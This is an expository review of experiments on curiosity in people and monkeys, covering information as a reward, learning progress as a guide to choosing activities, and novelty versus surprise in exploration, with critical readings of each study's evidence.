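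This result is hard to explain with any rule that calculates reward from probabilities alone, as the usual formulas for surprise and information gain do. People seem to care how much is at stake as well as how unsure they are. The result may not apply to trivia, though, because answers to trivia questions have no amount of money attached.

The monkeys also valued news more the earlier it came before the juice, and a separate group of 210 people preferred early news to late news, even though neither the monkeys nor the people could act on it.

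### Good news and bad news

Medical Xpress (2018) describes an experiment by Caroline Charpentier and colleagues in which 62 people could choose whether to learn the results of lotteries, which counted whether or not they looked. They would pay to learn the result when they expected good news and to remain ignorant when they expected bad news. Charpentier suggests that beliefs, like events, can be pleasant or unpleasant in themselves.

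Information gain is never negative, so a learner who sought only information gain would never pay for ignorance. The simplest repair is to add a second term:

value of information = a × uncertainty + b × how good the news is likely to be

The weights a and b describe how much a person cares about each part. The second part is negative when the person expects bad news, and if it is negative enough, they will prefer not to know.

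*Curiosity or savouring?* (Van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the two parts add up in this way. In its lottery task, people were more curious about gains than losses, and more curious about uncertain results than predictable ones. Uncertainty raised curiosity about both gains and losses, and the researchers found no sign that its effect differed between the two. They conclude that people have two separate motives, to reduce uncertainty and to hear good news. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) found both motives in monkeys that could search a screen for signs of a coming reward.

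People show a weaker version of the same preference with trivia questions. Marvin and Shohamy had other volunteers rate how positive or negative each question was. The odds that people waited for an answer were 31% higher for positive questions than for neutral ones, and almost unchanged for negative ones. A negative trivia question is rarely bad news for the person reading it, which may be why people didn't avoid the answers.

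People sometimes seek information that is almost certain to disappoint them. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026), Lau, Sakaki and colleagues analysed data from 38 participants who decided how far to inflate a cartoon balloon. A bigger balloon earned more points, but a balloon that passed a random limit burst and earned nothing. After a balloon survived, participants could learn its limit by waiting up to six extra seconds. The limit did not help them predict the next one, and it nearly always showed that they could have won more. Participants were often willing to wait, and they felt worse after learning the limit. A desire to reduce uncertainty, unlike a desire for good news, can explain this choice. However, the participants received no bonus for their points, so their regret was probably mild.

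### Does effort make people less curious?

People value most rewards less when they have to work harder for them. If curiosity is the expectation of a reward, it might fall as the work increases. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 419 people in total.

In the first experiment, 82 students saw 40 trivia questions. Before seeing each answer, they had to press a key either 15 times, which took about 3 seconds, or 60 times, which took about 12. They knew the number of presses when they rated their curiosity. The average rating was 3.53 out of 7 for answers that required 15 presses and 3.56 for those that required 60.

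In the second experiment, 174 people from a wider range of ages uncovered the answer letter by letter and gave their ratings after the first letter, once they had felt how tedious the task was. Effort again made little difference to curiosity, except that people who were almost sure of the answer and had no choice about continuing were slightly more curious when the task was easy.

Half of the participants in the second experiment could skip the remaining letters. They continued for 4.9 out of 10 easy answers and 4.1 out of 10 hard ones, so effort did affect their choices. Curiosity had a much larger effect. People continued 5% of the time when their curiosity rating was lowest and 83% of the time when it was highest. Judging by the sizes of these effects, the 36 extra key presses for the remaining letters deterred people about as much as a drop in curiosity of a quarter of a standard deviation.

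In the third experiment, students could fail to get an answer. To see one, the 163 students had to find a hidden word in a grid of letters within nine seconds. Those who tried solved 95% of the easy puzzles and 42% of the hard ones. Among students who had to attempt every puzzle, average curiosity was 4.18 before an easy puzzle and 4.17 before a hard one. Students who could skip puzzles skipped hard ones more often than easy ones.

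These results favour a model that separates value from cost, as in the example of the book on atomic clocks. Curiosity ratings seem to reflect only the value of the answer. If the woman at the bus stop finds that her phone battery is dead, she may decide that the answer isn't worth a trip to the library, but she is just as curious. The third experiment suggests that the chance of success doesn't affect the rating either. Liquin proposes that people imagine having the answer and judge how much they would learn from it, ignoring the obstacles.

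A person's choices therefore depend on more than her curiosity. Kang's students faced the same price for every question, so what they bought can still show which questions made them more curious. But if pupils skip a long reading and would have finished a shorter one, a teacher can't conclude that the subject bores them. In a model with separate terms for curiosity and effort, people would search more if information were easier to get, without being more curious about each question. Their interest might then grow only because they found more answers.

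The result does not show that information differs from food, because people asked how much they would like a slice of cake would probably give the same answer whether it was in their kitchen or across town. The finding also relies on people's reports of their own curiosity, which may be inaccurate. Finally, the effort was unrelated to the questions, whereas in a chemistry course, hard work may be a sign that learning will be slow, which might make students less curious.

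### From shared brain activity to a shared mechanism

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, often becomes more active when people expect food or money. It receives dopamine, a chemical messenger, from neurons in the midbrain whose firing follows the reward prediction error. If information is a reward, the striatum should also become more active when people expect information.

Kang and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 students as they read 40 trivia questions. Questions that aroused more curiosity produced more activity in the left caudate, which is in the upper part of the striatum. This remained true when the researchers controlled for confidence, so the students were not merely looking forward to being right. But the evidence was weak, because the active area was tiny and the researchers did not correct for testing many locations in the brain. They also found no effect in the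 nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum that often responds to expected rewards.

Later experiments strengthened the case. The review *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reports that in a 2014 study by Matthias Gruber and colleagues, activity in the midbrain, the nucleus accumbens and the upper striatum rose with curiosity. In the shock experiments, Lau and colleagues compared curiosity directly with hunger. For both kinds of prize, the lower striatum was more active while people watched the trick or saw the food if they went on to accept the gamble, and the activity extended into the upper striatum as they decided.

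The theory predicts this overlap, but so do other theories. Kang's team pointed out that the striatum also responds to unpleasant events and becomes active when people hold something in mind or prepare to move. People also pay more attention to things they want, so attention alone might produce the overlap. In the balloon experiment, for example, the caudate and the nucleus accumbens were more active when participants discovered that they could have won more points, which is hardly a reward. Because the scans could be explained in other ways, Kang's team did not rely on them and went on to test whether students would pay.

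Scanners also measure the combined activity of very large numbers of neurons, so a scan could show one active region even if neighboring neurons responded separately to food and to information. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded from single neurons in two of their monkeys and found this arrangement in the pallidum, which receives signals from the striatum. One neuron there responded to information but not to juice, and another did the reverse. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* (Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander, 2022) likewise describes separate but interacting systems in the human brain.

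The same recordings contain the best evidence for a common currency. In the lateral habenula, a small structure that influences dopamine neurons, many neurons tracked the combined value of a lottery's information and juice. Their activity helped to predict which lottery a monkey would choose. When the researchers passed a weak current through the habenula while a monkey considered a lottery, its choices shifted as if that lottery had lost some of its value. This is evidence that habenula activity affects choices, which a brain scan alone could not show. The monkey brain therefore seems to process the values of information and juice partly separately at first, then combine them before the monkey decides.

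In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani and colleagues (2020) gave some volunteers L-DOPA, which increases dopamine, and others a placebo. People on the placebo sought more information about possible gains than about possible losses, but people on L-DOPA did not show this difference. This makes dopamine's role look less simple than setting the value of all information. If that were its role, the drug should have made people seek more or less information of every kind.

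### Do people learn the value of information?

Paying for information shows that people want it now. Reinforcement learning also requires that people adjust what they expect next time based on the rewards they receive, and the evidence that they do so is much weaker.

Most of the evidence that information acts as a reward concerns memory, which also improves when people expect money. Twelve students from Kang's study returned 11 to 16 days after a trivia session for a surprise test. When they had first guessed a question wrong, they were more likely to remember the answer if they had been curious about it. Later studies found the same effect. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* (2022), 23 people recalled 63% of the answers they had been very curious about and 40% of the others. Participants in Gruber's study even had better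 memory for unrelated faces that appeared while they were waiting for an answer they wanted.

Marvin and Shohamy tested the role of the information prediction error, which they measured as satisfaction with an answer minus curiosity about the question. About a week later, 66 participants returned and recalled three quarters of the answers they had waited for. Each point of curiosity multiplied the odds of recall by 1.26, and each point of prediction error multiplied them by 1.19. Marvin and Shohamy conclude that the gap between expected and received reward drives learning, rather than the absolute value of the information.

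Their numbers do not support this conclusion very well. Suppose a participant rates her curiosity 3 for one question and 6 for another, then rates her satisfaction with both answers 6. The prediction errors are +3 and 0, so the odds of recall are proportional to 1.26³ × 1.19³ = 3.4 for the first answer and 1.26⁶ = 4.0 for the second. She is slightly less likely to remember the answer that exceeded her expectations than the one that only met them. The results show that people remember satisfying answers, but not that it matters whether an answer exceeds or falls short of expectations.

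Remembering an answer is also different from learning that answers of that kind are worth having. If a reader is disappointed to learn which snake smells of cucumber, then under the update rule she should be less willing to wait for the next fact about snakes. She might remember the answer and still skip the next question. To test the rule, researchers would have to make the answers on one subject more satisfying than those on another, then see which subject people give up more time or money to hear about.

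## Do people choose activities by how fast they are learning?

Reading a trivia answer takes a few seconds, but someone learning chess must repeatedly decide whether to continue and what to practise next. If learning progress is the reward, she should stay with an activity while she is improving and leave once she has mastered it or stopped improving. To test this, researchers let people choose freely among activities of different difficulty, pay them the same whatever they choose and however they perform, and compare their choices with their performance.

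### Sixty-four games

An early study found no sign that people choose activities by how fast they are learning. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, had 52 people play short computer games. In each game, 25 dots crossed the screen, and the player pressed a key as each one passed the centre. The games differed in speed, and in the fastest ones players caught only about 10% of the dots. Players could choose any games they liked, but had to play at least 70 games and for at least 20 minutes. One version of the experiment offered 7 games and two others offered 64.

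People organised their play without being told to. They began with slow games and moved on to faster ones, and most tried the fastest, which they could not have mastered. They repeated games much more often than they would have by choosing at random. In one version, they could ask for a new sequence of dots at the same speed. They tended to do this at speeds they found easy, but to replay the same sequence at harder speeds, which looks like practice.

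Nineteen people who had chosen among 64 games played five of their games once more at the end of the session, then rated how much they had improved at each one and how much they would improve with five more tries. Neither rating was related to which games they had chosen (the correlations were −0.06 and −0.05). Ratings of past improvement correlated only weakly with real improvement (0.10) but more strongly with average scores (0.58), so people apparently thought they had improved most at the games they were good at.

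The study is a weak test of learning progress, and Baranes and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Catching dots is a physical skill that improves slowly, and at some games people got worse, so there was little progress to follow. People might also respond to progress while they play without being able to report it afterward. Baranes and colleagues suggested that progress might guide people better where learning is fast and conscious, or where it differs clearly between tasks.

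### Four families of monsters

Oudeyer and Gottlieb later helped to design a task that people could learn faster. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 382 people who played online with four families of cartoon monsters. On each try, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

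In the easiest family, the monsters differed in only one feature, which determined the food they liked. For example, a monster with a big flame liked fries and one with a small flame liked salad. In the second family, the monsters differed in two features, but only one of them mattered. In the third, the food depended on the combination of both features. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

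Players tried each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. They received $1 regardless of performance. Ten and colleagues asked 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal except to finish.

Many people challenged themselves without being told to. Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered once a player got 13 out of 15 guesses right. Among people who weren't instructed to learn, 65% mastered at least two families and 28% mastered all three learnable families. Among those who were instructed to learn, 45% mastered all three.

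The instruction also did some harm. People who had it chose the random family 37% of the time, compared with 23% for the others, who chose the easiest family most often. Players who failed to master all three learnable families therefore tended to fail because they chose activities that were too hard for them if they had the instruction, and too easy if they did not.

Someone who considers only her score can mistake the random family, which is impossible to learn, for one that is difficult, because her score is low in both.

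### A model with two terms

Ten and colleagues modelled the choices by giving each family a utility, meaning its value to the player at that moment:

utility = w₁ × share correct + w₂ × learning progress

The share correct is the fraction of the player's last 15 tries at that family that she got right. Learning progress is the absolute difference between her share correct in the first 10 of those tries and in the last 9, so the two stretches overlap. Because the difference is absolute, getting worse also counts as progress, which is disputed. The softmax rule turns the utilities into probabilities of choosing each family.

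The weights w₁ and w₂ are fitted separately for each person, and either can be negative. A person with a negative w₁ prefers families where she is often wrong.

Suppose a player gets everything right in the easiest family. In the third family, she gets 10 of 15 right, including 5 of the first 10 and 7 of the last 9. In the random family, she gets 7 of 15 right, including 4 of the first 10 and 5 of the last 9. The table gives the utility of each family for two kinds of player with this record.

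| Family | Share correct | Learning progress | Utility if w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 0 | Utility if w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, mastered | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Third, being learned | 0.67 | 0.28 | −0.67 | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.47 | 0.16 |

A player who seeks difficulty prefers the random family, while one who seeks progress prefers the family she is learning. The random family still has some appeal to the second player, because luck moves her score up and down, which registers as progress under this formula. Pure guessing produces an apparent progress of about 0.14 on average. Someone who followed the formula strictly would therefore avoid mastered activities more than impossible ones.

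Ten and colleagues compared models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each quantity it has to fit, so lower scores are better. After excluding 17 people who had not mastered any family, they found an average AIC of about 492 for the two-term model, compared with 693 for a model that assumed random choice. These scores roughly correspond to giving the family a person actually chose a probability of 38% under the two-term model and 25% under random choice.

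The two-term model also did better than models that used only the share correct or only learning progress. It had the best score for 71% of people who were instructed to learn and 74% of those who were not. Its average lead over each person's next-best model was about 22 points, although the lead was very small for some people.

### What the better fit means

Adding learning progress to the model can improve its fit whether a person consistently seeks progress or avoids it, so the sign of the weight on progress matters. Ten and colleagues rescaled each person's two weights so that their squares added up to 1, which keeps only their signs and relative sizes. On this scale, the weight on progress averaged 0.08 for people without the instruction and 0.06 for people with it, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups.

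If everyone's weights had pointed in a random direction, the average would have been 0 and the standard deviation 0.71, which is not very different from the observed values. Many people must have had negative weights on progress. The study is good evidence that people's choices are sensitive to progress, but it does not show that people in general seek it. The instruction to learn did not change the average weight on progress, but it lowered the weight on the share correct from 0.26 to −0.23, so it made people seek difficulty.

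Ten and colleagues then compared two groups at the extremes, which together contained only about a quarter of the participants. The progress-driven group had a large positive weight on progress and a weight near zero on percent correct. The group driven by percent correct had a weight near zero on progress and a strongly negative weight on percent correct, so they preferred activities they got wrong more often. Among the progress-driven people, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group. After about 80 free choices, the group driven by percent correct moved increasingly towards the random family, while the progress-driven group did not.

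The theory of learning progress predicts this, but the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers formed the groups using weights fitted to the same choices. If someone spends most of her time on the random family, her fitted weight on the share of correct answers will be negative, since that family has the lowest scores. She will also have less time to master the third family, so the difference in mastery follows from how she spent her time, whatever her motive was.

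Success might also produce the weight on progress, rather than result from it. Suppose two equally stubborn players keep choosing the third family, but only one works out the rule. Her score rises while she is playing, so fitting the model to her choices gives a positive weight on progress, while fitting it to the other player's choices does not.

Another difficulty is that people tend to stay with an activity for several tries in a row, which can make anything that changes during play look like a cause of their choices. Ten and colleagues checked for this by adding a term for how familiar each family was, and both original terms still mattered. Researchers could test the idea more directly by controlling progress. Two groups would play the same game with the same average score, but one group's scores would rise while the other's stayed level. If people choose by progress, the first group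 should play for longer.

### Staying, leaving and moving on

The model of Ten and colleagues treats every try as a new choice among four options. But a person who switches activities first decides to stop and then decides what to do instead, and may make these decisions in different ways. The 2022 study by Poli and colleagues, the source of the signed formula for learning progress, examined the two decisions separately.

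In that study, 55 adults guessed where one of three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch characters at any time and received nothing for good guesses. One character usually hid in the same area but at very unpredictable spots within it. Another hid at more predictable spots within an area but often moved to a new one, and the third was in between. People's guesses improved over time for the second and third characters but not for the first, which they also liked least.

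People were slightly more likely to leave a character when their progress fell. An increase of one standard deviation in progress multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.88, which would lower a 20% chance of leaving to 18%. The character's novelty had no clear effect on when people left.

Novelty mattered much more than expected progress when players chose which character to go to next. If the other two characters were otherwise equally attractive, one standard deviation more novelty would raise a character's chance of being chosen from 50% to 71% (odds ratio 2.39), while one standard deviation more expected progress would raise it only to 56% (odds ratio 1.27). Novelty attracted players less as the game went on. Modirshanechi and colleagues found that in tasks with many steps, novelty can distract people even when exploring doesn't help them.

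Poli and colleagues calculated progress from people's guesses, not from the kind of self-report that failed in 2014, but their result still depends on their formula. Expected progress is the last error minus the forecast of the next, so it is highest for a character when the last guess missed by more than usual. Someone who returns to a character to make up for a bad miss would look the same as someone who expects to learn from that character. Similarly, low progress means that the latest guess was worse than the one before, so a person might leave a character because she is annoyed at having just done badly.

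The study also supports signed progress, a different quantity from the one in the monster experiment. Chartouny and colleagues cite an arithmetic experiment from 2023 in which absolute progress explained people's behaviour better than signed progress.

### Children and infants

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, gave a touchscreen version of the hiding game to 102 four-year-olds in the Netherlands. They used data from the 87 who had played enough with all three characters. This time they included the size of the errors as a rival explanation.

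When the children switched, they tended to choose characters that offered more expected progress (odds ratio 1.42) and more novelty (1.34). The estimate for progress is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.99. The size of the expected error had no clear effect, so the children were not simply looking for an easy character or a hard one, though they could still have been returning to a character after a large error.

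It is harder to say what progress meant to these children, because as a group they did not get better at the game. Some improved while others did not, and the two kinds of children left characters for different reasons. Those who improved were more likely to leave when they were making little progress, as the theory predicts. Those who did not improve tended to stay with familiar characters and to leave when their progress was higher. (The results text and a figure caption give the reverse for this last finding, but the fitted coefficient and the discussion agree on this version.)

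Poli and colleagues suggest that some children may like familiar situations because they feel in control of them. They cannot tell whether staying with familiar characters kept some children from learning, or whether children stayed with them because they found the game hard.

An earlier study by the same group tested infants, who cannot play a guessing game, by tracking when they looked away. The infants watched sequences of events that followed a partly random pattern. They tended to keep looking while a sequence gave them a lot of information and to look away when it gave them little. This suggests that people respond to opportunities for learning long before they can talk about them. But the researchers measured information gain instead of learning progress, and an infant who looks away has not chosen another activity. The results fit the general idea that people leave when there is nothing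 left to learn better than they fit any particular formula for progress.

### Why people differ

The wide spread of weights in the monster experiment and the split among the four-year-olds both suggest that an average can hide several strategies. In *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024) examined whether personality could explain these differences. Autistic traits are common among autistic people but vary across the whole population. The researchers focused on one, insistence on sameness, which involves a need for predictability and a dislike of change.

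Seventy current and recent students played a longer hiding game, with four animals in each of three settings. They also filled in a questionnaire about their own traits, and 42 had a parent fill in one about them. The researchers did not ask whether any of the students had been diagnosed with autism.

Students whose parents reported less insistence on sameness were more likely to leave an animal early if their first few guesses brought little improvement. If they stayed longer, they paid more attention to how large they expected their next error to be. Students with more insistence on sameness usually stayed at first whatever happened, and only later began to leave when progress was low. They also improved more at the learnable patterns.

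It makes sense to persist with an activity at first, because changes in a score over the first few tries are mostly luck. A person who reacts to them immediately will give up on some things she could have learned. For example, a beginner at the guitar who judged her progress after ten minutes would probably quit. Choosing activities by progress works better for someone who waits until she has enough evidence to measure it.

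However, the results are fragile. When the researchers used the students' own questionnaires, they no longer found this change over time in how students used progress, and the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. When choosing the next animal, students preferred novelty regardless of their traits. Students who reported more insistence on sameness also favoured animals on which they expected to make progress, while those who reported less of it favoured animals on which they expected small errors. The parents' reports did not confirm this difference, but that analysis compared groups of only 14 and 17 people.

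The researchers also discarded the settings that came after a student reported getting bored, which left only the first of the three settings for 21 of the 70 students. They did this to study people who were playing out of curiosity. But if progress is the reward, a lack of it should be one of the main causes of boredom, so they may have removed some of the most relevant behaviour.

### Progress that does not appear in the score

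All of these formulas calculate progress from results, so they miss some of what people know about their own learning. Someone trying combinations on a lock scores zero until it opens, but she knows she is getting closer because each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues called this latent learning progress and tested whether people use it to choose goals in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*.

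Their 175 students played alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a student chose one of six potions, picked ingredients and their order, and found out whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two of the four available ingredients, which gives 12 possible recipes, and others needed all four, which gives 24. A student who has tried nine recipes for a two-ingredient potion without success has made no progress as measured by her score, but she has only three recipes left to try.

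Molinaro and colleagues measured a student's distance from a solution as the share of recipes she had not yet tried, or zero once she had found the right one. Of the several models they compared, one that combined this distance with her success rate best described about 63% of students. A version that added a preference about potions with related recipes best described another 22%, and a model that used success rate and observed progress best described only 12%. On average, students preferred potions that they rarely got right but that had few untried recipes left.

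This could help explain why so many people in the monster experiment seemed indifferent to progress. A player who eliminates possible rules one by one is learning, but her score may not show it until she finds the right one. Molinaro and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their measure works only where people can list the possibilities and remember which ones they have tried, so it would be hard to apply to an activity like playing the guitar.

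People might also prefer nearly solved potions because they want to finish what they started. Many students kept trying one potion until they solved it, so the potion they were working on inevitably came to have few recipes left to try. When Molinaro and colleagues added a tendency to repeat choices to their models, the ranking of the models did not change, so simple repetition is an unlikely explanation. However, wanting to complete a task and wanting to learn would still lead to many of the same choices.

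The students also differed a great deal. In the largest group, 75 people learned most of the recipes and used what they knew about one potion to solve others. Many students moved to a new potion only after solving the current one. But a group of eight kept making the same few potions successfully and ignored the rest. A reward for progress, whether latent or observed, cannot explain why they continued.

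### Do people enjoy progress?

People who have mastered a game often keep playing it for fun. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) used data from three video games whose players design levels for one another. If people enjoy making progress, they should like levels of intermediate difficulty best, because very easy and very hard levels teach them little.

The largest dataset came from Super Mario Maker, with 115,032 levels and more than 32 million attempts. Brändle and colleagues measured a level's difficulty by the share of players who failed to finish it, and enjoyment by the share who gave it a star. Players liked levels of intermediate difficulty most, as did players of the other two games, a puzzle game and a racing game. But Super Mario players also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones. They gave the most stars to levels about as difficult as they expected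 from the designer's label.

In one experiment, 98 people guessed the next number from a machine and could move to a new machine after three guesses. They stayed longest with machines whose numbers varied a little, and left sooner when the numbers were almost constant or varied widely. A simulated learner behaved similarly when it was set to leave once its estimate had nearly stopped changing. In another experiment with similar results, 44 people uncovered numbers on a grid and explored longest when neighbouring numbers were fairly similar. They also stayed longer on grids with higher numbers, although the numbers earned them nothing, so success seems to attract people even when it teaches them nothing more.

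A preference for intermediate difficulty is only indirect evidence that people find learning progress rewarding, because Berlyne's and Loewenstein's theories can predict it too. Brändle and colleagues had no record of how individual players of the video games improved, so they could only simulate progress. They cite a more direct test from 2023, in which Cutting and colleagues used a computer program to adjust a game's difficulty in a way that suppressed players' learning progress. How well the difficulty matched a player's skill then had no detectable effect on enjoyment. If people enjoyed a moderate challenge for its own sake, the match should still have affected their enjoyment. The result therefore suggests that the enjoyment comes from progress rather than challenge, although an experiment can fail to detect an effect for many other reasons.

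## Do people look for the new or for the informative when they explore?

In the monster experiment, participants could reach any family with one click, but exploration often takes more steps. A visitor to a city may have to ride past a dozen stops she knows well to reach a district she has seen only once, and she can't learn on the way whether the trip is worthwhile. To choose the trip, she has to value the steps in between for what they lead to.

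Tasks with many steps are harder for people to explore, and they also test theories of curiosity more stringently. When every option is one step away, a person can explore quite well by picking whatever she has tried least. Several theories predict that choice, so observing it doesn't help us tell them apart. Their predictions differ more when exploring takes several steps. Suppose a visitor can take a tram to the harbour, where she has been once, walk down an alley that probably leads back to the main street, or go to a market where the stalls change at random every day. If she seeks novelty, she takes the tram, even though she knows where it goes. If she seeks information gain, she tries the alley, because she isn't yet sure where it leads. If she seeks surprise, she goes back to the market day after day.

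People seem to look several steps ahead when they explore. In a thesis, Fox tested people in complex environments where actions had long-term consequences for exploration, and found that their choices were sensitive to those consequences. People who only counted how often they had tried each immediate option would not choose this way.

### Ten pictures and a goal

In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people to find a goal picture by clicking through ten others. Each picture had four disks below it, and each disk led to a particular picture. Seven of the pictures formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one disk led onward, one kept the participant on the same picture, and two led to a group of three trap pictures. At each trap picture, three disks led to trap pictures and the fourth led to the start of the path. Participants had seen all the pictures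 beforehand but didn't know how the pictures were connected, and the screen didn't show whether they were getting closer to the goal.

Participants needed 118 clicks to find the goal, whereas someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 on average. Before they first found it, they were already escaping from the traps faster and choosing the onward disk more often. This improvement is hard to explain with a standard model, because a learner who cares only about reaching the goal has no reward to learn from at this stage.

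Novelty can explain it. People keep falling into the traps, so the trap pictures soon become the most familiar, while those near the goal stay rare. Suppose a participant has clicked 100 times and seen one trap 24 times. If we add one visit to the count for each of the 11 pictures, that trap has a novelty of 2.2 bits, and a picture she has seen once has a novelty of 5.8 bits. If she knows a way to that picture through one she has seen five times, the two steps total 9.4 bits with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 4.1 bits for two more visits to the trap. Seeking novelty therefore takes her towards the goal before she knows where it is.

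Xu and colleagues compared 13 models, and the best one assumed that people seek novelty. During the first search, it correctly predicted 51% of individual clicks, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model based on seeking surprise predicted 46%. Another kind of model assumes that people start out expecting a reward from every action, so each disappointment pushes them towards actions they have tried less. The best of these predicted 36%. Two models in which people simply learn to recognise and avoid a few bad pictures did much worse than the novelty model.

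In the best model, surprise makes people learn faster rather than attracting them. After the fifth search, the researchers secretly swapped two pictures on the path. Participants then took 68 clicks on average to find the goal again, and they adapted quickly at the swapped pictures while keeping what they knew about the others. The model's learning rate was 0.06 after an expected result and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one. If an action has a value of 0.8 and then brings nothing, a learning rate of 0.06 lowers the value to 0.75, while a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. This lets people drop an old habit when the world changes without overreacting to small disappointments. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain also suggested that novelty and surprise are separate signals. Activity related to novelty began about 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and activity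 related to surprise began about 100 milliseconds later.

The case for novelty has two weaknesses. First, seeking novelty was an excellent way to find the goal in this experiment, so the results don't show whether people would still do it when it wasted time. Second, some of the models sought surprise, but none sought information gain. Xu and colleagues predicted that people who expected to find a second, better goal might spend a long time in a part of the environment full of rarely seen pictures. Testing this could address the first weakness.

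### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi and colleagues, a team with four of the same members, tested this prediction. Their environment had a path of six pictures and two traps, with three disks per picture. At the fourth picture, one disk led to one of 50 other pictures, chosen at random. From any of these, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. This random region contained no goal, and there was nothing more to learn there once people understood how it worked.

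Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goal pictures, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They did not know that each person would reach the same goal every time, as the chance of reaching a different one was only about one in a hundred million. The researchers randomly chose how much each person's goal was worth. Of the 57 people they analysed, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first search, people in the 2-franc group could therefore hope to find a better goal, while people in the 4-franc group had already found the best one.

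The researchers made sure that everyone entered the random region at least once. As the first search went on, people spent less time in the traps and more in the random region. In later searches, people whose goal was worth less searched for longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. The 2-franc group's fifth search was about as long as their second, although the statistical evidence for a constant length was only moderate. Even in the 4-franc group, some people kept returning to the random region.

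They were not simply lost. At the end, participants received a sheet with some of the pictures and drew the connections between them. For each link on the path, at least 75% drew it correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The sheet also included one of the 50 random pictures, which 28% of participants linked to the fourth picture on the path. Half of them had never gone directly from one to the other, so they must have worked out the connection from how the region behaved.

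### Four models of the same clicks

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to these choices. In three of them, simulated participants sought money and one intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain or surprise. In the fourth, they sought only money and explored only because they started with high expectations of finding it. All four models otherwise combined planning with habit in the same way and used a softmax rule to turn values into choices. The importance of money and of intrinsic reward could differ between the three groups, so any of the models could predict more exploration in the 2-franc group than in the 4-franc group. The models differed mainly in where they predicted people would explore.

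The models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters each, and a model this flexible can fit noise in the data as well as real patterns. A model that had fitted only noise would predict new people's choices poorly, so the researchers used threefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into three sets, fitted each model to two of them, and measured how well it predicted the choices of people in the third. They repeated this until each set had served once as the test.

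A model comparison can also favour one model regardless of how people behave. To check for this, the researchers used model recovery. They simulated groups of 60 participants with each of the four models, then ran the same comparison on the simulated choices. It identified the model that had generated the choices every time.

Novelty was the best model for most of the real participants, with information gain a distant second. It was also the best model within each of the three groups, and it came closest to reproducing 43 summary measures of behaviour, such as the time people spent in the random region. The researchers excluded 13% of simulated novelty-seekers for taking far too long, compared with 35% of simulated surprise-seekers and 10% of real participants. The 10% includes two people who quit.

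Information gain did worse at explaining why people persisted in the random region, even though the models allowed for forgetting. People forget what they have learned and can learn it again, and the models' counts of past results could fade in a similar way. The random region could therefore go on providing a little information instead of none, which gave information gain some chance of explaining the persistence. A second version of the comparison, with a different form of forgetting, had the same winner.

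The novelty model's lead over the other models is more impressive than its accuracy. It correctly predicted just over 40% of choices in the first search, when guessing would get 33%, and just over 60% in the fifth. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as ways of summarising data and do not claim that the novelty model shows how the mind works.

### Are people subject to the noisy-TV problem?

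People in this experiment were mildly susceptible to the pull of randomness. Suppose a participant has seen one random picture twice and a picture on the path 12 times. If we add one to each count, the random picture has 2.1 bits more novelty, even if she knows that the region is random. She would need 600 visits to the region to see all 50 pictures 12 times each, but the median search took fewer than 100 clicks. Unlike many of the simulated surprise-seekers described earlier, nearly all the people left the random region and collected their money.

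The random region was also more appealing than a screen of static, because the pictures were distinct and people chose when to see the next one. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare exploring it to changing television channels and to scrolling through social media when there are more rewarding things to do. The social media comparison is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because videos can be funny or useful in ways the random pictures were not.

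The hope of more money makes the results harder to interpret. People in the 2-franc group knew that better goals existed but could not know that the random region contained none, so searching there was reasonable, at least for a while, even without curiosity. The model without an intrinsic reward was supposed to represent this kind of hope, and it did poorly. This suggests that the hope of money affected how much people explored, while novelty affected where they explored.

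But participants could still have used novelty as a clue rather than a reward, since it makes sense to look for a hidden picture among pictures one has rarely seen. The model without an intrinsic reward did not include this strategy, because it linked the expectation of money to rarely tried actions, not to rarely visited places. The same doubt applies to the 2021 experiment, where participants also knew there was a goal to find. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may work out during a search whether novelty is a useful sign.

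The 4-franc group provides a better test of novelty as a reward, since these people had no more money to hope for. Some of them still explored the random region, which is evidence that it was attractive in itself. However, the group was small, and they drew less accurate maps than the 2-franc group (an average score of 0.44 against 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of their visits may have been mistakes.

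### Making things that make more things

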